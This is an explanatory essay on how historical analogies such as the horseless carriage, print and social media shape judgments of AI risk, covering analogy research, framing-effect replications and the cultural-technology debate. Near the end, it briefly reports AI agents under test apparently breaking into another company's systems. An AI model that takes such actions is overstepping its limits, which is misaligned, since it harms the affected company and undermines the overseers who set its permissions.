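# Historical analogies for AI and their effect on the assessment of its risks and capabilities

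## How a comparison with the past becomes a category for judging AI

Historical analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) are comparisons between AI systems and things that people already knew, such as the printing press, electricity, the atomic bomb, an autopilot or an employee. Politicians, engineers, judges and journalists use them, mostly because new technologies lack the settled vocabulary of old ones. These comparisons also influence which questions people ask about AI. People who call an AI system a product will ask whether it is defective, while those who call it a weapon will ask who else has one. How much this matters depends on whether AI shares the relevant property with the thing it is compared to. That has become harder to judge since AI systems began to carry out long tasks on computers without a person approving each step.

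People called the early motor car a "horseless carriage". The name was accurate but incomplete. It drew attention to the missing horse and to what the car shared with a carriage, such as the seat, wheels and driver, but not to the engine, fuel or speed. It also made the loss of the horse sound like pure gain, although a horse will usually refuse to walk into a wall whatever the driver does, and the car had no equivalent safeguard.

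The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan (1966) gave a related example when he said that the first motor cars came with holders for buggy whips. He presented this as common knowledge, so it is safer as an illustration than as history. A year later, in *The Medium Is the Massage*, McLuhan (1967) gave the habit its best-known description: "We look at the present through a rearview mirror." In a less well-known remark, recorded in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*, McLuhan (1979) admits that he was wrong about the mirror, because a driver who looks into it sees the cars that are about to catch up. Defenders of historical comparison would make much the same argument.

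### The terms

An analogy uses a familiar thing (the source) to draw conclusions about a less familiar one (the target). A metaphor makes the comparison implicitly, as in "the AI race". In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) uses that phrase to show how a metaphor highlights some features of its target and hides others, since describing AI development as a race draws attention to speed and away from safety. He also complains that researchers in different fields define "frame" so differently that they credit frames with effects that were not part of the original theories.

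A carried-over assumption is something true of the source that people take to be true of the target without checking. An inherited category is a class, such as "tool", "product" or "chatbot", that people formed for earlier technology and now apply to AI systems. Turning an analogy into a category has greater consequences because a category usually comes with rules and routines. Nobody has to act on a comparison between an AI system and a product, but once a regulator classifies the system as a product, there is a form to fill in and an office that handles complaints.

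A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to make an estimate about a new one. An insurer who set premiums for the first motor cars using records of carriage accidents would have been using carriages as the reference class, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice.

### When an analogy supports an inference

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner showed that a good analogy depends on the relations two things share, not on how many features they have in common. A battery is comparable to a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. The fact that both tend to be cylindrical is irrelevant to the analogy.

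Her theory divides what a person knows about the source into attributes, which describe a single object (the sun is yellow), and relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). When people interpret an analogy, they discard the attributes and try to keep the relations. "The atom is like the solar system" therefore implies that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

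Some relations drop out too. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet. The two statements have the same form, yet only the first goes over to the atom. Gentner explains this with what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one that a higher-order relation such as "causes" ties together. In a notation close to hers, the reader starts from

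CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]

and arrives at

CAUSE [ATTRACTS (nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus)].

Mass belongs to this system, because if the planet outweighed the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Temperature plays no part in it. The opposite extreme from a good analogy is what Gentner calls a mere appearance match, such as comparing a sunflower to the sun because they look alike. Things matched this way share attributes but no relations, and the comparison explains very little.

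These rules describe how people arrive at an inference, but an inference can follow all of them and still be false. Gentner treats whether to accept it as a separate question. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) gives an example of a helpful analogy, light as water waves, and a misleading one, chemical processes as something like putrefaction. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists the checks to make after drawing an inference. The mapping has to be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what people already know about the target, and if the reasoner has a goal, the inferences should be relevant to it. The check against existing knowledge is weak for a new technology because so little is known about it, and an assumption carried over from the past can pass simply because nobody has looked for evidence against it.

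People are also rather bad at recalling a good source for an analogy, even though they can recognize one when they see it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, had participants read a large set of stories. Later, participants read new stories that resembled the old ones in different ways and wrote down any old story they were reminded of. They also rated how well inferences from one story would hold for the other. Participants mostly remembered stories that had a surface likeness to the new ones, but they judged how sound a match was by its shared relational structure.

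The same paper reports results on a classic puzzle that asks how to destroy a tumour with rays without burning the flesh around it. About 10% of people find the solution, which is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 30% find it if they have first read a story about soldiers converging on a fort, and about 75% do if they also get a hint that the story might be relevant.

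Critics objected that recalling stories in a laboratory is an artificial task, and that people produce far more analogies when they want to persuade someone. In a later experiment, which Gentner describes, people therefore had to argue a case using films they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the deeper structure matched. Surface resemblance is still a useful guide in ordinary life, where things that look alike often work alike. People also get better at recalling cases by structure as they gain expertise, so an expert's comparison deserves more credit than a non-expert's first impression.

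### Leaders who reasoned from one past case

Studies of decisions about war have reached similar conclusions. Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain why the United States intervened in Vietnam. Khong argues that analogies shaped the deliberation itself and were not just used to justify the decision afterwards. He argues that three of them account for the government's choices: the Munich settlement with Hitler in 1938, the Korean War, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, quotes Khong's explanation that such comparisons are chosen "on the basis of superficial similarities", which is close to what the story experiments found.

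According to The Strategy Bridge's *A Strategist's Cast of Characters*, President Lyndon Johnson drew on Munich and Korea when he should perhaps have looked to Dien Bien Phu. That may well be right, but it is easy to say now. People were making all three comparisons in 1965, when nobody knew how the Vietnam War would end.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May reviewed several decades of American decisions. According to Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, they found that debate jumped straight to what to do, officials accepted key presumptions without examining them, and speakers used history as a simple analogy from whatever past they happened to remember. Neustadt and May recommended listing what is known, what is unclear and what is merely presumed, then listing the likenesses and differences for any analogy that comes up. May thought that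 a group unable to name at least three of each should keep talking. The book applies both lists to President Truman's handling of the Korean War, according to Small Wars Journal.

Neustadt and May's example of success is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers raised analogies sparingly, argued about them, and dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful. They kept the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, which Donato credits with persuading Kennedy against the strike. The case suggests that leaders can use analogies well. Neustadt and May chose their successes and failures knowing how each had turned out, which makes their method look somewhat better than it otherwise might, but the lists take little effort and probably do little harm.

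### Where metaphors act on technology policy

A president can drop an analogy when the meeting ends. In technology policy a comparison may last for decades, because people build research programmes and statutes around it. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, traces how this happens in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review from 2023. He uses the term "foundational metaphor" for a comparison so deeply embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is one, and he finds metaphors at work at five stages:

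1. They influence what people invent. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between man and machine, and Soviet science came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that might think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987.
2. They influence who studies the effects. The comparison of software code with legal text encouraged lawyers to examine what code does in society, and not only the techniques behind it.
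3. They help to set the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries won support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. The same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".
4. They frame the making of policy. If AI systems are "products", product-safety law seems to fit them, although it may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.
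5. They affect how courts apply the law. People suing the makers of image generators called the models "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests copying. Others answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests that copyright law has nothing to object to.

Much of this is argument rather than measurement. Maas collects other scholars' claims, and in some of the examples the facts could have produced the same result under any description, as with mines, which maim people whatever they are called. Isolating the effect of the words requires experiments in which only the label changes.

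Maas also gathers 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five themes. The table gives a few analogies from each theme and one thing they lead a policymaker to look at.

| Theme | Examples | What comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | brain, black box, alien | whether anyone can explain the system (black box) |
| How AI works | agent, optimization process, "stochastic parrot" | how the system responds to goals and incentives (agent) |
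| How people relate to AI | tool, animal, slave, "mind children" | reliability and engineering (tool) |
| What AI is for | companion, judge, weapon, "the new electricity" | spread across industries and who gains from it (electricity) |
| What AI does to the world | pollutant, "black swan", catastrophic risk | the quality of information online (pollutant) |

Metaphors for AI conflict with one another. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives the example of a black box, which nobody can see into, and an organism, which scientists can study and explain. Maas concludes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This seems right about metaphors but too generous about what people infer from them. "AI is a tool" may be neither true nor false, but people can check whether "this system does nothing until a person uses it" is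 true.

### Chatbots and agents

The two inherited words that matter most for current systems are "chatbot" and "agent", and both can describe the same underlying large language model. Developers train this kind of program on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. On its own, the model takes in text and produces more text.

In a chatbot, a surrounding program passes the conversation so far to the model, displays the reply and waits. The reply is the only output, so bad advice about a medicine causes harm only if someone acts on it.

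An AI agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the program gives the model a list of actions it can request, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. The model produces a request in a fixed format, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This can go on for hundreds of steps with little or no human input. Autonomy is the degree to which the system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It depends a good deal on how the developer sets up the loop, because the developer can require approval for every command or for none.

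In Gentner's terms, a chatbot and an agent may have identical attributes, including the same model and chat window, but differ in a causal relation. A chatbot's output has its effect through a person who reads it and acts, while an agent's output can cause the effect directly. Because the two look alike, an agent will bring a chatbot to mind even though the comparison fails on this causal relation. The boundary has also blurred in practice, since many products that companies sell as chatbots can now search the web or run code.

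The word "agent" used to mean mainly a person who acts on someone else's behalf, such as an estate agent. Calling an AI system an agent can suggest that it is loyal and understands its instructions, even if nobody has checked. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of dozens of recent studies, found no detailed analysis of "agent" as a metaphor.

### Three questions for any comparison

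Neustadt and May's lists, together with Gentner's distinction between relations and surface features, suggest a short test for any historical comparison with AI.

1. What does the comparison carry over? "Horseless carriage" brought along the driver and the road, but also the pace of a horse and an animal that would not walk into a wall.
2. Which part of it does the risk judgment rest on? A person who thought motor cars safe for a village street because carriages had been safe there was relying on the pace and the animal. The wheels had nothing to do with it.
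3. Does the AI system have that property? The answer has to come from the system itself, from what it can do, which actions it can take without approval and what it has done under test. More history will not settle it.

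## What experiments show about the effect of a label

Psychologists test the effect of a label by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving both groups the same facts under different names. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the name is the likely cause. Researchers call this a framing effect, a change in people's judgment caused by describing the same facts differently.

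A label could change how much people trust an AI system, how risky they think it is, or what they want the government to do about it. These attitudes don't have to change together. For example, someone may trust a chatbot with their holiday plans and still want strict rules for the company behind it. One well-known series of experiments tested whether a single word can change policy preferences, though on crime rather than AI.

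### Policy preference

In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. A later verb matched the metaphor (crime was "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood), but the crime statistics were identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the suggestions into enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and reform, such as improving schools or the economy. Among students who read about a beast, 74% suggested enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

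The researchers had predicted this from a small survey about real beasts and viruses. People who imagined a wild animal loose in a city wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. People who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. In Gentner's terms, the students carried over the relation between a threat and its remedy, but not attributes such as the animal's fur. They seemed unaware of having done so, since only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report and most pointed to the statistics.

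Four more experiments, with paid online participants, narrowed down how the effect works. A single word in the opening sentence was enough to produce it, but just having the word in mind was not. When participants first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, 64% of one group and 65% of the other suggested enforcement.

In the last two experiments, participants chose which of four issues to investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose to look into the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. This result comes from only 178 people, but it is probably the most worrying of the five for anyone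 assessing a new technology, because a label that affects what people investigate will also affect what they find.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that the report contained other phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could extend either metaphor, so the single word may not have produced the effect by itself. They also noted that no group had read a neutral version and that nobody had measured participants' opinions beforehand. They ran four experiments of their own, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, in which some people read that crime was simply "a problem". Participants ranked five policies.

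The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. The first three had about 250 participants each and, by the researchers' calculation, less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. In the fourth, which had 1,026 participants, 53% of the beast group put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of the virus group and 56% of those who read about a problem.

In the two experiments that asked for opinions both before and after the report, participants favoured enforcement more after reading it, whichever version they read. News of rising crime may matter much more than the word used to describe it. But the first question was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about the city in the report, so the change of question could explain some of the shift.

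Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement depended on how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, was classified. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of the data from Steen's largest experiment with data from 526 new participants, and analysed it with the policy counted first as enforcement and then as reform. When it was counted as enforcement, the virus group appeared to favour enforcement more than the beast group did, the opposite of the original finding. When it was counted as reform, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement.

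They then removed the ambiguous policy and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because in both cases a direct comparison of the two percentages falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers reach the threshold in the combined data with a regression that also includes age, sex and political party, and in the two-policy experiment by testing whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Both methods are legitimate, but a robust effect would not depend on which test was used.

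A German replication has a similar problem. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, gave a translation of the original report to 115 students and graduates and found the expected difference. But they used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

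The table gives the share of people in each group who chose enforcement (or, in the third and fourth rows, chose to investigate it).

| Experiment | People analysed | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: metaphor repeated, open answers | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011: one word, open answers | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011: one word at the start, four issues to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
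| 2011: one word at the end, four issues to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment, five policies | 697, plus 329 who read "problem" | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: combined data, five policies reclassified | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| 2015: two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor moved opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about 8 points. That comparison did not hold up in their two-policy experiment of 2015, where the metaphor moved opinion by about 8 points and Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. The whole series of experiments suggests that one word can probably shift policy preferences by a few points in some conditions, but that it does not come close to overriding what people already believe.

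It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI. Most people have had opinions about crime for years. They may have fewer about AI, so a label could affect their views more. But many people now use AI systems every day, and that experience may shape their views more than a word in a news report. Without checking that crime is a comparable case, we can't assume that "tool" and "agent" would shift support for AI regulation by the same few points that "beast" and "virus" shifted views on crime.

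### Trust and willingness to use a system

Some experiments on how labels affect trust and use have looked at AI itself. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people used what appeared to be a conversational AI system to compare holidays in New York, Berlin and Paris and pick one. A hidden person wrote the replies, which is known as a "Wizard of Oz" study. Before the conversation, each participant saw a metaphor for the system, chosen using other people's ratings of its warmth and competence. A toddler, for instance, was rated as warm but not very competent, and a shrewd executive as competent but not very warm. The person writing the replies did not know which metaphor the participant had seen.

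Participants rated systems described with low-competence metaphors as more usable and were more willing to adopt them and cooperate with them, even though a human was behind every system. The researchers explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. Someone who expects a system to be as capable as a toddler will be pleasantly surprised to get sensible advice about flights.

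Warmth had the opposite effect. People who expected a warm system viewed it more positively and talked to it for longer. So even within one experiment, flattering labels did not consistently help or hurt.

A further study asked people which systems they would like to try, and they preferred metaphors that suggested high competence as well as warmth, a reversal of the earlier preference for low competence. A company therefore has a reason to advertise its system as an expert even if users will then like it less. Khadpe and colleagues also point to chatbots whose reception fits the pattern, such as Microsoft's Xiaoice, marketed as an "empathetic ear", and its Tay, marketed as an "AI that's got no chill", which Microsoft discontinued after users provoked it into antisocial behaviour. The two products differed in many other ways, so the comparison is at most an illustration.

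These ratings measure satisfaction, and satisfied users may not be well informed about the system. The experiment did not test whether a modest label leads users to trust a system too much, which might happen if the system easily exceeds their low expectations and so seems more reliable than it is.

People also have their own metaphors for AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited 12,933 Americans through an online platform between May 2023 and August 2024, around 1,000 in each of twelve months. The sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers removed answers that an AI system had probably written, which left 11,790 metaphors.

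The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used a clustering program to group answers with similar numbers. They merged the resulting 50 groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god, a thief and a "synthesizer", which covered comparisons such as a chef combining ingredients.

The researchers also scored how human-like each metaphor made AI sound. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it". The score is

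log [P(he or she) / P(it)],

so a positive value means that the human pronouns fit better. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero, because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". A related method measured warmth and competence.

Over the period, measured human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Different people answered each month, so these figures show a change across the public but cannot show that any individual changed their mind. AI products were also changing quickly, and people may have been describing the changes they saw in them.

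The metaphors and the scores together accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. People who saw AI as warm, competent or human-like tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. These are correlations, and the attitude could easily come before the metaphor, since a person who already resents AI companies for using artists' work has an obvious reason to call AI a thief. The survey by Cheng and colleagues is good evidence that metaphors reveal people's attitudes, but it was not designed to show that metaphors create them.

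The travel experiment, in which competent-sounding metaphors lowered people's ratings, does not necessarily contradict the survey's link between competence and trust. The survey recorded general impressions of AI, while participants in the experiment rated a particular system just after using it. The experiment also found that a reputation for competence made people more willing to try a system, and this finding is closer to what the survey measured.

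### Perceived risk

Trust and perceived risk are related, but a system can seem both competent and dangerous. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied both in an online experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial advice system designed to seem either more or less human. The experiment tested the system's design rather than a label, but calling software an "assistant" or giving it a person's name relies on much the same response to human-like features.

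The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on a judgment of ability and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on warmth and emotional connection. Overall, the more human the system seemed, the more people trusted it in both senses, and the more they trusted it, the less risk they saw. Among people who knew little about finance, a more human-seeming system was associated with more cognitive trust and, through it, lower perceived risk. Among those who knew a lot, it was associated with higher perceived risk.

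The analysis relied on how human the system seemed to each participant, which can differ even between people looking at the same screen. A trusting person may see a chatbot as more human and its advice as less dangerous, without one perception causing the other. Earlier results are also mixed. Reani and colleagues explain that when Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines, the machines seemed riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful.

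Participants also judged only the risk of following the system's recommendation, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people would judge an agent that can move the money itself.

### Duration and expertise

Researchers measured most of these effects within minutes. Participants in the online crime experiments of 2011 finished the whole study in five or six minutes. Those in the travel experiment gave their ratings straight after a single conversation, though Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which expectations formed before using a service still affected people's evaluations weeks later. Owners of a product with a name such as "Autopilot" see that name for years. Repetition might strengthen or weaken the effect, and short experiments don't test which. Metaphors also affect which information people look for, which suggests one way an effect could last after people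 have forgotten the word.

Remembering the word does not seem to protect people much from its influence. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported that crime metaphors influenced even people who could not recall them. In the pooled data of the 2015 reply, about 65% of participants remembered the word, and they were as likely to give answers that followed it as participants who had forgotten it. However, remembering a word is different from recognizing that it might mislead, and a trained analyst might be better at recognizing this.

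It is much less clear whether labels affect experts. The crime experiments used students and online workers, not police chiefs. The finance study comes closest to testing expertise, and it suggests that knowledge changes the response to human-like design and may even reverse it. But that knowledge was of finance, and an experienced investor may know very little about how an AI system works.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It finds that professionals use competing frames too, ranging from AI as an ordinary software tool to AI as a human-like coworker or "digital mind". They used these frames to deal with practical difficulties such as deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society.

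The interviews show that experts think with such comparisons, but not that the comparisons change their conclusions, because nobody assigned the comparisons at random. An engineer may call a system a tool because they have studied it and concluded that it behaves like one. A direct test would give safety evaluators the same log of a system's actions, call the system an "assistant" for a random half of them and an "agent" for the rest, and compare how serious the two groups judged its mistakes to be.

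## Print, the internet and social media: AI as a medium

People who compare AI to print, the internet or social media treat it as a medium that carries words from some people to others. If a printed pamphlet libels a politician, one person wrote it and another decided to print it, and courts have had centuries to work out which of them is liable. The comparison suits large language models fairly well, because people wrote most of the text that developers train them on, but it suits AI agents less well, because an agent can issue a damaging command that no person wrote or even read.

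### AI as a cultural technology

The most developed version of the comparison appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argued that it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents. They place them with writing and print, which give people access to what others know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which help large numbers of people to coordinate. The argument has five steps:

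1. People have always depended on information that other people gathered. Writing, print, film and internet search each gave them access to more of it.
2. Large societies also need to organize this information. Markets, elections and bureaucracies do so by reducing a great deal of detail to something simple enough to use.
3. Large models do both. Developers train them on an enormous body of human text, and users can then summarize, recombine or restyle what is in it.
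4. Intelligent agents do something else. They perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models are fundamentally different, and "scaling" (giving the same designs more data and computing power) will not change that.
5. The history of print, markets and bureaucracies is therefore a better guide to the effects of large models than speculation about superintelligent machines.

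The second step depends on the idea of a lossy representation, meaning an incomplete, selective summary that can't be turned back into the original. The main example is a price. If the price of coffee doubles, a café owner knows enough to order less or charge more, but she can't tell from the price whether frost killed the crop or the dockworkers went on strike. Prices are useful because they leave out nearly everything, but sometimes they leave out something important, such as the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues make the same point about central banks, which watched a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market.

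Language models are lossy too. They estimate how likely each word is, given the words before it, so the probability of a whole text is

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Training captures common patterns better than rare ones, so a model tends to be most accurate about situations that come up often in its training text and least accurate about unusual or new ones. It can also produce a likely sentence that is false.

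Cosma Shalizi, the statistician among the four authors, put the case more bluntly in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025). He explains that a prompt fills the place to the right of the bar in a formula like the one above, and the model then samples what tends to come next. Telling a model to "be an agent" therefore produces the kind of text that follows a description of an agent, rather than an agent. Shalizi denies that these models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He thinks worrying about them growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

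To explain why so many people see AI as an agent, Farrell and colleagues point to storytelling, which has always used invented characters to pass on information. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In *Large language models are cultural technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, a political scientist, adds an explanation that the anthropologist Scott Atran gave for belief in gods. People evolved to detect predators and other agents quickly, so they also see faces in clouds and intentions in computers. That may well be true, but it can't show that a particular system is not an agent, because people detect real predators with the same instinct.

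### The 2026 essay

In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They now write mostly about social technologies, especially bureaucracy, and prefer the term "coarse-graining" for a simplified representation of something complex. They also pay more attention to who gains from what a representation leaves out.

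Farrell and Shalizi take their best example, the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago, from the historian William Cronon. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, could then mix good grain with poor grain until the blend barely qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grading system looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect some people to have the same difficulty with AI.

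Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay also addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They argue that even a system that roughly approximated AGI would be lossy, because every statistical model performs worse in unusual cases in exchange for performing better in common ones. According to research they quote, a human official can use an unusual case to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, perhaps with misplaced confidence. This argument is harder to overturn than the 2025 claim that scaling would not produce agents, because it doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent.

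In the essay, Farrell and Shalizi mention agents only in passing, mostly as something enthusiasts hope will replace civil servants. They say they are not trying to predict the future, though they offer a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts think.

### Risks that a medium carries

Comparing AI with earlier media and markets draws attention to several risks that people who think mainly about superintelligence can easily overlook. One is misinformation, which people also feared, with some reason, when print and television were new. The evidence about AI is mixed. Farrell describes work by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who are fairly optimistic because people are good at finding flaws in other people's arguments. Other researchers he quotes worry that people could still miss a model's errors, because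 its wrong answers are usually plausible and may even sound more plausible than the truth.

Another risk is a more uniform culture. The sociologist Max Weber worried that markets and bureaucracies would make societies duller and more alike, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would introduce people to other ways of life. Farrell and colleagues see both possibilities in large models. A model that works best on common material could pull everyone towards the average, but developers could also build groups of models with different perspectives and have them argue with one another.

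Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers make more money when writing is cheap. Large models sharpen this conflict because they process so much writing at once and because a few companies own them. Farrell and colleagues describe someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter as entering a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants. Few of those applicants will ever know about it, let alone be paid.

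These concerns would deserve attention even if nobody ever built an AI agent. The comparison mostly leaves out harm from actions that no person chose. It partly covers this, since nobody chose the financial crisis of 2008 either. But a market crisis results from the decisions of many people, any of whom could have decided differently. An AI agent can cause harm while pursuing a person's goal without anyone making a decision in between.

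*The declining potential for agency with LLMs* quotes a user of Anthropic's Mythos model who noticed the change in ordinary work. The user describes paying for a result and judging it, while the work itself happens "in hundreds of small choices I never get a vote on". Nothing had gone wrong in this case, but a printer who let a press make that many choices about a text would have trouble holding the author responsible for its contents.

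### Whether scaling produced agents

By early 2026 some people who shared this critical view of language models thought it needed more work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, wrote that anyone thinking critically about these models now faced a harder problem, the "agentic turn". Companies were selling agents less as systems that know things than as systems that build things, including software that acts in the world. Unlike a library card catalogue, an agent can take actions itself, and in July 2026 OpenAI concluded that agents it had been testing had probably broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

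This does not strictly refute the 2025 claim by Farrell and colleagues that scaling alone would not turn models into agents. Besides scaling, developers trained models specifically for long tasks and built software that lets the models run commands. The *Science* article also uses a demanding definition of an agent, which includes setting new goals, but a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

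The reassurance many readers would take from the claim has held up much less well. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts to close the gap. An agent that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass does something similar, so it is hard to see why it has less of a goal. According to Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues had also argued that language models are poor at discovering new things because they have no direct contact with the world. An agent that runs code has some contact with the world, at least with the part inside a computer. It usually doesn't learn from this permanently, as a child would, but it can correct a mistake before the task is over.

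Farrell and Shalizi could reasonably reply that the model still only produces text and that the agency lies in the software and institutions around it. Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, provide some support for this, drawing on sociology and the history of AI research to challenge the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. On this view, the break-in at Hugging Face was the work of a system that included the models, the program that carried out their commands, and the people who decided what that program would allow.

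Software developers seem to agree that a model's surroundings matter. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes two retreats on the future of software development. At the first, early in 2026, nobody had heard of "harness engineering", the design of the software around a model. By July it had its own session. Participants discussed how to guide a model by controlling what it reads, and how to use automatic sensors. One participant kept the agents' instruction file below 200 lines, because models tend to focus on only part of what they are given.

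The reply helps decide who is responsible, since it points to people who could have set tighter permissions, but it gives less support to the original conclusion. A much weaker model in the same harness would get much less done, so the model must be contributing something. And if the agency belongs to the whole arrangement, evaluators should test the whole arrangement for dangerous behaviour, as people worried about agents have been asking them to do.

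Farrell and Shalizi also cite 2026 research in which models tended to become "hot messes" as they went on reasoning, a problem that scaling did not readily solve. This offers some reassurance about the risk of a machine with a coherent secret plan, but much less about the risk of giving a model access to one's files.

### The lesson of social media

People who compare AI to social media usually make a point about timing. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act when it needed to on social media and had an obligation to do better on AI. Two months earlier, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had written in the *New York Times* that social media was humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity had lost. The AI they meant was the fairly simple algorithms that choose what each user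 sees.

On this account, people learned too late that a company that sells advertising earns more when its users stay longer. It therefore has a reason to design feeds and notifications that hold their attention, even when this is bad for them. By the time legislators took much interest, the companies could afford excellent lawyers and their products were part of daily life.

California's "Adam's Law" of 2026, whose main requirements take effect in July 2027, applies this lesson to "companion chatbots". According to *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, by FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes the law, companies must give minors default settings that only a parent can unlock. These turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications and time limits are familiar from arguments about social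 media. Other parts have more to do with chatbots themselves, such as the rules against claiming to be human, encouraging a minor to hide the conversations, or using "excessive praise or flattery".

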